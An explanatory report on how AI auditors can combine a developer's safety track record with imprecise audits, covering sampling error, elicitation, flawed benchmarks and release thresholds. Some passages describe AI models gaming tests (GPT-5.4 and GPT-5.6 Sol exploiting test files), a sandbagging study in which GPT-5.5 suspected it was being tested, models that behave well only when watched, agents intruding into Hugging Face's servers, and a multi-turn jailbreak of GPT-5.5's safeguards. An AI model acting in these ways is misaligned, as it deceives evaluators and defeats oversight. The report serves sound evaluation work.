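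New training methods also weaken the record, because past results are evidence about the methods that produced them. New uses weaken it as well. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) noted that in recent incidents models had pursued whatever goal they were given persistently and resourcefully, often with harmful side effects. An earlier model's refusals of dangerous requests in conversation may be a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it has credentials and a long task to finish.

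The people behind a developer's track record may also leave. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at leading AI companies had publicly quit within a week of each other. A departure matters most to an auditor if the person who left built or ran the safeguards the record depends on. Policies can change even faster. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

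An auditor can allow for such changes by giving older releases less weight. Suppose a developer's average safety typically drifts by 5 points from one release to the next, which adds a variance of 25 each time. In the earlier example, the estimate of the developer's average from one past model had an error variance of 100. If that model is four releases old, the variance rises to 200 and the evidence counts half as much. A sudden break, such as a new kind of safety claim, calls for a larger reduction in weight than steady drift does.

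### Two disputes from 2026

Anthropic changed its best-known safety commitment in February. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* describes the May 2025 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's index describes the February change as a retreat from promising to pause unilaterally to promising to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index and, later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar commitments.

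One defence of the change is that a company that pauses alone may only give the lead to less careful rivals. Another is that openly withdrawing a promise the company no longer intends to keep is more honest than leaving it in place until it matters. Anthropic has endorsed a pause on the condition that the leading companies in several countries stop together under terms everyone can verify. The same index that criticises the retreat still ranks the company first, partly for its transparency, its comparatively detailed framework and its commitments to third-party audits.

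Critics went much further in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, of using "safety branding" to win over investors and the public, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the statement, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories six days later. One of them is Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. His signing is consistent with Anthropic having the best grade in its field, since that grade is only a C+.

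The statement is about Anthropic's aims and promises, and it offers no evidence that the company's models behave worse than other companies' models. An auditor who accepted all of it would have good reason to stop relying on Anthropic to pause by itself, and to doubt its other promises more. But accepting it should hardly change the score the auditor expects the next Claude model to get on a test of deception, for example. Even an auditor who rejected the statement should stop relying on the old pause commitment, because the company has withdrawn it.

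The OpenAI dispute concerns openness. In October the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Chan, Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He also told Chan that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not say exactly what the researchers had done.

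Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company that punished candour might dismiss these researchers and cite confidentiality, and so might a company that was enforcing a reasonable rule. Unless an auditor has some idea how often each kind of company would do so, the dismissals should change their view of OpenAI's motives only a little. Employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an evaluator may say less to the next one, even if the company was in the right. An auditor at OpenAI should therefore be less reassured than before when staff don't complain. However, OpenAI has since admitted METR and three other groups as embedded assessors, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to shut evaluators out in general. Neither side's account is much evidence of whether OpenAI's next model will be safe.

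### Choosing the reference class

An auditor could compare a new model with the developer's other models, earlier versions in the same model family, models from the same country, or other models whose weights are public. Philosophers and statisticians call this choice of comparison group the reference-class problem.

A company's score can differ widely from its national average. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the five American-owned companies average 1.78 but range from 0.65 to 2.66. Using that average for xAI would overstate its score by more than a full grade point, and xAI scores below two of the three Chinese companies. Of the three companies with failing grades, one is American, one Chinese and one European. Country did matter for the Seoul promise, since all three Chinese signatories had failed to publish a framework, compared with five of the other seventeen. But that is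 evidence about publishing, and the institute says its ratings for companies without a published framework largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment.

Knowing whether a model's weights are public is useful for judging the risk of misuse, but much less useful for predicting whether the model will deceive its users.

A developer's next model usually resembles earlier models in its own family more closely than it resembles the developer's models as a whole, but a family has fewer members. Suppose models in one family typically differ by 4 points instead of 6, and the other assumptions of the earlier example stay the same. With one earlier model from the family, the variance for the next model is 64, which is higher than the 56 with four assorted models from the same developer. With two earlier models from the family, it falls to 46.

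The auditor can use more than one group. A multilevel model estimates the family's average, moves it towards the developer's average if the family has few members, and moves the developer's average towards the industry's in the same way. The data then determine how much each group counts. But someone still has to choose which groups to include, and an auditor who chooses after seeing the audit result can easily pick the ones that justify the conclusion they wanted. It is safer to write down the choice before seeing the result.

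### Records made of earlier audits

Shared errors also weaken a clean record that consists mostly of earlier audits that found nothing.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a developer's methods put the same hidden flaw in all of its models, and each audit has a 50 percent chance of finding it. If the audits succeed or fail independently, one clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw to 11 percent, and four lower it to 1.5 percent. Suppose instead that every audit uses the same test, which either always detects this kind of flaw or never does, with equal probability. The first clean audit again lowers the probability to 11 percent, but the next three clean audits leave it there, and so does a fifth clean audit, of the new model, with the same test.

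Real tests do share blind spots. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares how three developers reported tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in a format that asked for one correct answer to each question. When the test's makers used the harder format they recommend, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. Scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling. If so, repeating it on later models would have kept missing any improvement.

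Relying on the developer's own information creates the same dependence and may be hard to avoid. Buck expects third parties to generate only a small part of the facts relevant to a risk assessment and the companies to report the rest.

Some evidence comes from outside the developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its servers by OpenAI's agents without relying on OpenAI's tests. FAR.AI attacked four companies' safeguards itself, so it didn't have to rely on the companies' claims about how strong the safeguards were.

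### Estimating release-to-release variation

The formula for combining a record with an audit requires T, the variance in true safety among one developer's releases. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Wang and colleagues provide it, because they grade companies rather than successive models. FAR.AI's July comparison can't provide it either, because it included only one model from each company.

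Developers' own reports are hard to compare. Reed and colleagues found versions of the same virology test in the reports of all three developers, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores without confidence intervals. An analyst who pooled such results could easily mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

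A good data set would have several releases from each of several developers, all tested by the same outsider with the same test and the same effort at elicitation (bringing out everything a model can do). The analyst could remove any steady trend, use repeated runs to measure how much of the remaining variation was noise, and subtract that noise to estimate T.

Public leaderboards could supply such data. The Artificial Analysis index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, and the company keeps a live leaderboard for new models. But the index only measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A developer's models could be very consistent on that measure but vary widely in how they behave as agents on long tasks, so T needs a separate estimate for each kind of safety.

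The estimate would be rough at first. With five developers, four releases each, a true T of 36 and a test noise variance of 64, it would typically be off by about 37, roughly the size of T itself, even if all five developers had the same T. Using ten developers would reduce the typical error to about 26. Keeping five developers but cutting the noise variance to 16 would reduce it to about 19, and would take four times as many test items if the noise is all sampling error. There are few frontier developers to add, so longer tests of existing models are the more practical way to find out how consistent each developer is.

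## Why audits of AI models are imprecise

An audit's error variance, E = B + s/m, is the sum of systematic error, B, and sampling error, s/m. Longer tests reduce only the sampling error, which an auditor can estimate from the test results. Systematic error can be much larger, and people usually find it only by examining the test itself.

### Error from limited testing

The standard error of a model's pass rate is the typical size of its sampling error. If the model passes a share p of m independent items, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/m. A model that passes 90 percent of 100 items has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Testing it on ten times as many items would cut that to roughly a third, or about 1 point.

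An error of 3 points corresponds to a variance of 9, which is small compared with the variance of 56 left by the track record of four past models in the earlier example. If pass rates measured safety directly and had no other error, 17 independent items would be enough to outweigh that record.

Real tests rarely do so well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Many specialised tests are that short because experts have to write the questions. In simulated tests with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true pass rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time.

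The usual formula for the standard error fails when a model passes every item, because it gives zero however short the test was. If a model refuses all 20 dangerous requests in a test, the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a 95 percent interval for its true refusal rate of about 84 percent to just under 100. The model could therefore still comply with one dangerous request in seven.

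### Related items and repeated runs

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of a reading test with several questions about each passage, where a model may do well on all the questions about an easy passage and badly on all those about a hard one. Likewise, a safety test with 100 items, made up of 20 scenarios in five wordings each, may be only slightly more informative than a test with 20 items.

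*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, reports, citing a 2024 paper by Miller, that standard errors can more than triple once the analysis allows for related answers. If the standard error of the 100-item test tripled from 3 points to 9, its variance would rise from 9 to 81, and the four-model record would deserve more weight than the audit even if the audit had no systematic error.

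Evaluators often run each item several times, but the repeats can add little precision. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times per prompt. On average, a model either passed or failed a problem on all five runs about 80 percent of the time, so most repeats added nothing. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14 percent. Counting every run as a separate item would have made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, the data could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard.

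Whether those intervals are too narrow depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Repeated runs can settle the first, but an estimate of the second also depends on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. An auditor nearly always needs the second, because users will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

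Repetition helps more with agents, which take many steps to finish a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small early differences led to different solutions. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should in theory make its output repeatable, didn't remove the variation.

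One of these agents solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard formula gives a single run of 500 tasks a standard error of about 2.1 points, so roughly half of the sampling variance came from the agent's inconsistency. Averaging many runs would remove that half, but *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

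Newer agents' scores still vary between rounds of testing. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents optimise software, the standard deviation across three rounds ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The ranking hardly changed, because most of the agents' scores were further apart than that.

When an agent is inconsistent, its average score is also a poor measure of the danger. The agent that averaged 34.4 percent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study had five attempts at each task. It solved 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once and only 15.5 percent every time. If the tasks were cyberattacks and the attacker could easily retry, 52.9 percent would be the relevant number.

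### The width of a time-horizon estimate

METR's time horizons show how large sampling error can be in one of the best-known measurements of AI capability. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long experts take on each of its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model several times on every task, fits a curve to how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

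METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The group calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and re-estimating the time horizon from each sample. One of the researchers behind the method, writing for METR (2026), had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

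The interval was so wide mainly because the test had few long tasks. Later in January, METR (2026) released a larger version with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimate for Opus 4.5 barely changed, to 5 hours 20 minutes. The interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, as expected, since more testing reduces sampling error.

METR estimated from the same tasks that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, even the narrower interval for Opus 4.5 covers about nine months of progress. Someone who extended the trend to the model's release date, without ever testing the model, might have estimated its time horizon about as accurately. The trend is based on many such measurements, so their sampling errors partly average out.

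Better models soon outgrow the larger test too. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's interval also leaves out some sources of error that running the models more often would not correct. In March, METR (2026) examined the choices behind its estimates and found that most of the reasonable alternatives would lower the 50 percent time horizons of recent models. Fitting different curves lowered them by up to 35 percent. Correcting for errors in the estimated length of tasks might lower them by around 30 percent, although any reduction from zero to 60 percent was consistent with the analysis. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the other lengths were estimates.

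### Elicitation and test software

Weak elicitation is a common source of systematic error. A model's score depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a model may finish a long task in one harness but never in a simpler one. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's cyberattack exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the important parts stayed available to the model.

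Audit results also depend on how many tokens, the units of text a model processes, the model is allowed to use. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest limit. An auditor who had stopped at 10 million tokens could have repeated the test many times and got consistent but misleadingly low results.

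Changing the test software doesn't always matter so much. When METR moved from its own software to a system developed by the UK institute, it tested five models on both. Two of them had significantly higher success rates on the old software. The estimated time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. These differences are much smaller than the intervals around the estimates. But METR set up both systems and tried to get good performance from each, and an auditor with less time or less access may not be able to do the same.

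Readers often can't tell from a published result how much effort went into elicitation. Reed and colleagues examined reports from three developers and found that none gave full details of elicitation for any test of chemical or biological knowledge.

### Faulty and leaked test items

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be a carefully checked test. OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three experienced engineers and kept 500. Developers then widely used the test to report progress in coding. OpenAI treats coding ability as relevant to catastrophic risk because capable models could speed up AI research.

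OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported significant faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems the company re-examined. Its o3 model had not solved these problems consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. Most often, the automatic checks required details that the problem never mentioned. One check required a function with a particular name, so a correct solution with any other name failed. Other checks tested for features that the description had left out.

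These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole test. A model that solved every fair problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so much of the apparent remaining gap in ability was due to faults in the test.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. OpenAI used one model to question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the test. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem, which means they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, its reasoning showed that it recalled a setting from the software's release notes. The checks required that setting, but it was not in the problem description.

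Faulty checks lower the scores of models that haven't seen the answers, and leaks raise the scores of those that have, so an auditor can't assume that the two errors cancel. The same score could come from a strong model that has seen little of the test or a weaker one that has seen a lot of it.

Keeping test items private reduces the risk of leaks, but it can still be hard to tell why a model scores differently on public and private items. When METR left out its public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR thought the high scores on them were legitimate because most of the difference came from a few problems of a type the model is generally good at, which would mean that the drop resulted from which tasks were included rather than from a leak.

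### Models that exploit the test

A model can also get credit without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer in the test's files. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting the test, and discounting those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

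When a model cheats on a task, an auditor can count the attempt as a failure or a success, and neither is obviously correct. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case counting a failure understates its ability. Counting a success gives it credit for work it never did. More runs would produce more cheating to classify, but the auditor would still have to decide how to classify it.

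### Models that recognise the test

Models that can tell they are being tested create a problem that is harder to correct. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it understood that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly. But according to OpenAI's playbook, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 percent of these samples, and in none of the samples from a comparison condition.

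GPT-5.5's suspicion that it was being tested didn't lower its scores. But a model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to be honest, so its answers are weaker evidence of what it would do if it saw no sign of a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but never when it suspects a test. An auditor will measure a rate of about 5 percent if the model suspects a test half the time, and zero if it always does. A larger sample would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. If the model's written reasoning shows when it suspects a test, the auditor can use only the samples where it doesn't and recover the true rate of 10 percent. This fails if the model suspects a test without writing it down.

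### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

Tests for dangerous capabilities are more likely to miss an ability than to find one the model lacks. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do it, but failure has possible causes besides a lack of ability. The auditor may have used a poor harness, stopped too early or tested a model that was holding back.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can do something dangerous. The test detects the ability 60 percent of the time if the model has it, and gives a false positive 2 percent of the time if the model doesn't. A positive result is then 30 times as likely if the model has the ability, so it raises the auditor's probability from 50 to 97 percent. A negative result is only about 2.5 times as likely if the model lacks the ability, so it lowers the probability from 50 to 29 percent.

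Better elicitation mainly strengthens negative results. If the test revealed the ability 95 percent of the time, a negative result would lower the probability that the model has the ability to about 5 percent instead of 29. A positive result would raise it to 98 percent instead of 97. An auditor who wants to reassure people about a model therefore must put far more effort into elicitation than one who only wants to show that a danger exists.

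Tests of safeguards have the same asymmetry. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the attack going over many turns. This proved the safeguards could be broken. If the institute had tried only simple prompts and failed, it would have learned only that those prompts didn't work.

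Tests that leak or that the model exploits are the main exception, because they can make the model look more capable than it is. An auditor can usually check a success, though, by reading what the model did, but can seldom tell from a failure what the model could have done with more help. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report a result as a lower bound if performance is still improving when they reach the limit of what they can try.

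The weighting formula treats good and bad surprises alike, but an auditor testing for dangerous abilities should give bad results more weight. Reed and colleagues also found that none of the three reports specified what would have disproved its conclusion about the model's capabilities, so readers can't tell how hard the developer looked for a different answer.

### Which audits can outweigh a record

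A confirmed dangerous ability or broken safeguard should outweigh any track record. A working attack on the new model shows that its safeguards can be broken, even if the developer's earlier models all had strong ones.

A large test of ordinary behaviour can probably outweigh a record too. For example, an auditor could test whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests, using a thousand varied, private items that the auditor has checked. Sampling error would be about 1 point, and the model would be unlikely to behave differently in the test, since a real user might send the same requests. The result would still apply only to plainly harmful requests, and a determined attacker would try other kinds too.

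Comparisons can be more accurate than absolute scores. METR notes that its errors are somewhat smaller when it compares models, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. An auditor who tests a new model and the developer's previous one on the same items, with the same harness, may therefore measure the change between them more accurately than the new model's capability. This advantage disappears if the new model cheats more than the previous one, recognises the test more often or needs a different harness to do its best.

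A short specialised test deserves much less weight relative to the developer's track record. If a model passes 90 percent of 100 independent items, the four-model record in the earlier example deserves more weight than the test once systematic errors typically exceed about 7 points. Errors of that size are quite plausible, since the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified could lower a model's score by as much as 16 points.

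Estimates of the most a leading model can do are also unlikely to be more informative than a developer's good track record, at least while the test has few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. The trend across earlier models may be just as informative as such an estimate, unless the new model departs sharply from that trend.

When a model often recognises that it is being tested, clean results on tests for deception or sandbagging are the audit results least likely to outweigh the developer's track record. Nobody knows how large the resulting systematic error is, and it could exceed any plausible variation between one developer's releases. A track record based on similar tests would be no more reliable, so the auditor would need evidence from real use, where the developer's models had less reason to suspect a test.

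## When the track record settles the decision

A developer's record can get most of the weight in an estimate without deciding whether the model goes out. In the earlier example, the first developer's record predicted a safety of 80 and got 72 percent of the weight against the noisier audit. The estimate was therefore 57.6 points plus 28 percent of the audit score. If the auditor approves models with an estimated safety of at least 65, a score below about 26 would block this one, so the audit still matters. If the cut-off is 50, even a score of zero would leave the estimate above it, and the record settles the decision whatever the audit finds. (A zero would be so surprising that the auditor should recheck the assumptions, but the formula alone would approve the model.)

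A track record can also settle the decision with less than half the weight. When the audit was more precise, the record had only 39 percent of the weight, but it still contributed 31 points. With a cut-off of 30, no audit score could have blocked the model.

### The release threshold

Release is usually a yes-or-no decision, so it is simpler to classify models as safe or unsafe and audit results as pass or fail. The prior is then the probability that the model is unsafe, based on the developer's track record. An audit's sensitivity is the share of unsafe models that fail it, and its specificity is the share of safe models that pass it.

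Take an audit with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Unsafe models fail it 80 percent of the time and safe ones 10 percent of the time, so a fail has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the model being unsafe. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 20/90, or about 0.22. To update, the auditor converts the prior into odds (the probability that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe) and multiplies:

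posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the release threshold from the losses caused by the two possible errors. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected loss when the posterior odds that the model is unsafe are below 1/L. If an unsafe release is 20 times as harmful as a needless delay, the threshold odds are 0.05, or a probability of 4.8 percent.

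The mathematics can't determine the value of L. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats the balance between the two errors as a value judgement that regulators have more legitimacy to make than companies do. It recommends a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse.

### When the audit can change the verdict

The audit affects the decision only if the auditor would block the model after a fail and release it after a pass. With L at 20, the auditor should block the model after a fail if the prior odds are above 0.05/8 (a probability of about 0.6 percent), and release it after a pass if the prior odds are no higher than 0.05/0.22 (about 18.4 percent). If the prior probability is below 0.6 percent, the auditor should release the model even if it fails, and if it is above 18.4 percent, the auditor should block the model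 even if it passes.

A weaker audit, with 60 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, has likelihood ratios of 2 for a fail and 0.57 for a pass. Its result changes the decision only if the prior is between about 2.4 and 8.0 percent.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test only if it falls in between. The thresholds also account for the risks of the test itself, which narrow the middle range.

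An audit is less sensitive to rarer failures. Kaur calculates how often a model would pass a 520-prompt test by producing no harmful outputs, assuming independent prompts. A model that misbehaves on 1 percent of prompts would pass only 0.5 percent of the time, so the test's sensitivity is 99.5 percent. The sensitivity falls to about 41 percent if the model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand, and to about 5 percent at one in ten thousand. The same test could therefore outweigh a developer's track record for common failures and be almost irrelevant for rare ones.

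A highly sensitive test also provides little evidence if safe models fail it nearly as often as unsafe ones. Kaur compares two methods of attacking a model, both of which succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models. The first also succeeds against 10 percent of safe models, and the second against 85 percent. Five failed attacks with the second method are weaker evidence of safety than one failed attack with the first. Evaluators can measure sensitivity by testing a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result.

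### Higher stakes

As the cost of an unsafe release rises, the range of priors in which the audit decides moves towards zero:

| Cost ratio (L) | Highest acceptable probability that the model is unsafe | Better audit decides if the prior is between | Weaker audit decides if the prior is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.6% and 18.4% | 2.4% and 8.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.12% and 4.3% | 0.50% and 1.7% |
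| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.012% and 0.45% | 0.05% and 0.17% |

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the record can override a fail on the better audit only if the prior is below about 1 in 8,000, but it can now override a pass if the prior is above 0.45 percent. If a developer's models are safe 99 times out of 100, a new model would be blocked even after passing, because the remaining 0.22 percent probability that it is unsafe is more than twice the limit. As the stakes rise, a developer therefore needs a better record both to overcome a fail and to be approved after a pass.

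Few track records could justify a prior of 1 in 8,000. Under a rule from Laplace, after n safe releases and no unsafe ones, the chance that the next model is unsafe is 1/(n + 2), so ten safe releases give 1 in 12. At a cost ratio of 20, overriding a fail would take 39 safe releases with the weaker audit and 159 with the better one. At a cost ratio of 1,000, overriding the better audit would take nearly 8,000. The rule assumes no prior knowledge of how often models are unsafe. An auditor with good evidence that most models are safe would need fewer releases, but probably still more than any AI developer has.

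Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied the same kind of argument, which Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, paraphrase as "trust us" because we have built similar systems before. In their simplest illustration, an assessor has 5 percent doubt that a company's methods produce fault-free software at least 90 percent of the time, and 10 percent doubt that they do so at least 99 percent of the time. Ten earlier products then each pass 10,000 tests without a failure. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, the doubts fall only to about 2 and 7 percent. Running a million tests on each product hardly lowers them further. With 50 products instead of ten, doubt about the 90 percent claim falls to 0.05 percent, but doubt about the 99 percent claim is still about 5 percent.

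Stakes can also rise faster than the number of people at risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry's limit, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

Even at high stakes, a good record reduces the testing a model needs. In Kaur's example, L is 100 and the auditor wants to distinguish a model that misbehaves on 1 percent of prompts from one that misbehaves half as often. Starting from even odds that the model is the worse of the two, the auditor needs 915 prompts without a harmful output before releasing it. Only 458 would be needed if the record had already lowered the odds to 1 in 10. For a harm a hundred times rarer, the same record would reduce the requirement from about 92,000 prompts to 46,000, still far more than the safety tests Kaur reviewed contain.

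### A trusted developer fails and an unknown one passes

Suppose a trusted developer's record gives a prior of 2 percent, L is 20, and the new model fails the weaker audit. The probability that it is unsafe rises to only 3.9 percent, because 30 percent of safe models also fail this audit. That is below the 4.8 percent threshold, so the auditor should release the model. A fail on the better audit would raise the probability to 14 percent, so the auditor should then block it.

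How badly the model failed also matters. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that Pauker and Kassirer's method implicitly treats every test as a yes-or-no result with fixed accuracy. Many tests give a graded score, and the best cut-off then depends on the prior. Suppose safe and unsafe models' scores on the better audit follow normal distributions with the same spread. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 8 on average, but a model that only just fails has a ratio of about 1.6, and a score one standard deviation worse has a ratio of about 13. The trusted developer's model should therefore go ahead after a bare fail, when its probability of being unsafe is 3.2 percent, but not after the worse score, when that probability is 21 percent.

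This gives trusted developers an easier pass mark, and an auditor looking for reasons to excuse a familiar company could easily abuse it. Setting each developer's pass mark before seeing the score would make that harder.

Suppose an unknown developer's model passes, and the auditor's prior probability that it is unsafe, based on developers in general, is 15 percent. A pass on the better audit lowers that probability to 3.8 percent, so the auditor should release the model. A pass on the weaker audit lowers it only to 9.2 percent, so the auditor should block it. The developer may feel cheated after doing everything the auditor asked, but a pass on the weaker audit is weak evidence of safety because that audit passes 40 percent of unsafe models.

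The result for the better audit is sensitive to small changes in the prior, though. If the prior were 20 percent instead of 15, the same pass would leave a probability of 5.3 percent, and the auditor should block the model. Nobody knows enough about a new developer to choose confidently between 15 and 20 percent, so the auditor's decision would rest on a guess.

### When another test is worth its cost

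The auditor's third option is to test again. Further testing is worth doing only if it could change the decision, and its value is the expected loss from the errors it would prevent. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for funding trials of AI systems, separates two versions of this value. The expected value of perfect information is what it would be worth to learn the truth for certain, which is an upper limit on the value of any test. The expected value of sample information is what a particular imperfect test would be worth. The framework recommends a trial only if this second value covers the trial's cost, unless there is another reason to run it.

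The unknown developer with the 20 percent prior has a model that passed the better audit and now has a 5.3 percent probability of being unsafe. If the loss from blocking a safe model is counted as 1, blocking now has an expected loss of 0.95 and releasing has an expected loss of 1.05. The auditor could instead run a second, independent audit of the same quality and follow its result. The expected loss would then be about 0.31, with 0.21 from the chance that the model is unsafe and passes again and 0.09 from the chance that it is safe and fails. That is 0.64 less than blocking now, so if blocking a safe model means a ten-week delay, the second audit is worth doing even if it takes six weeks.

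For a model with a prior of 0.3 percent, perfect information would be worth 0.06, or about four days of delay. The better audit appears to be worth nothing, because even a fail would leave the probability below the threshold. Mungan shows that this kind of calculation leads to too little testing. If the audit gave graded scores instead of a pass or fail, about 40 percent of unsafe models would score badly enough to change the decision, and the audit would be worth about 0.015, or one day of delay. That is still too little to justify most audits.

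Another test is worth most when the probability is exactly at the threshold. A small mistake in the prior can also reverse the decision there, so auditors have good reason to collect more evidence in a close case before relying on the track record. However dangerous the model might be, though, another test is never worth more than the loss from blocking a safe model, because the auditor can always block the model instead of testing it again.

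People tend to stop gathering evidence too soon. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether job candidates had scored above a bar on a maths and science test. Participants knew what share of the men and of the women had scored above it, and could buy up to five imperfect clues about each candidate for 5 cents each. In nearly a quarter of cases they bought none. The median was two, although a perfectly rational evaluator would always have bought at least three. Participants who chose how many clues to buy made mistakes 25 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those who had to see all five. They were most often wrong about candidates who were unlike their group, such as strong candidates from the weaker one. An auditor would make the equivalent mistake by missing a trusted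 developer's one dangerous model.

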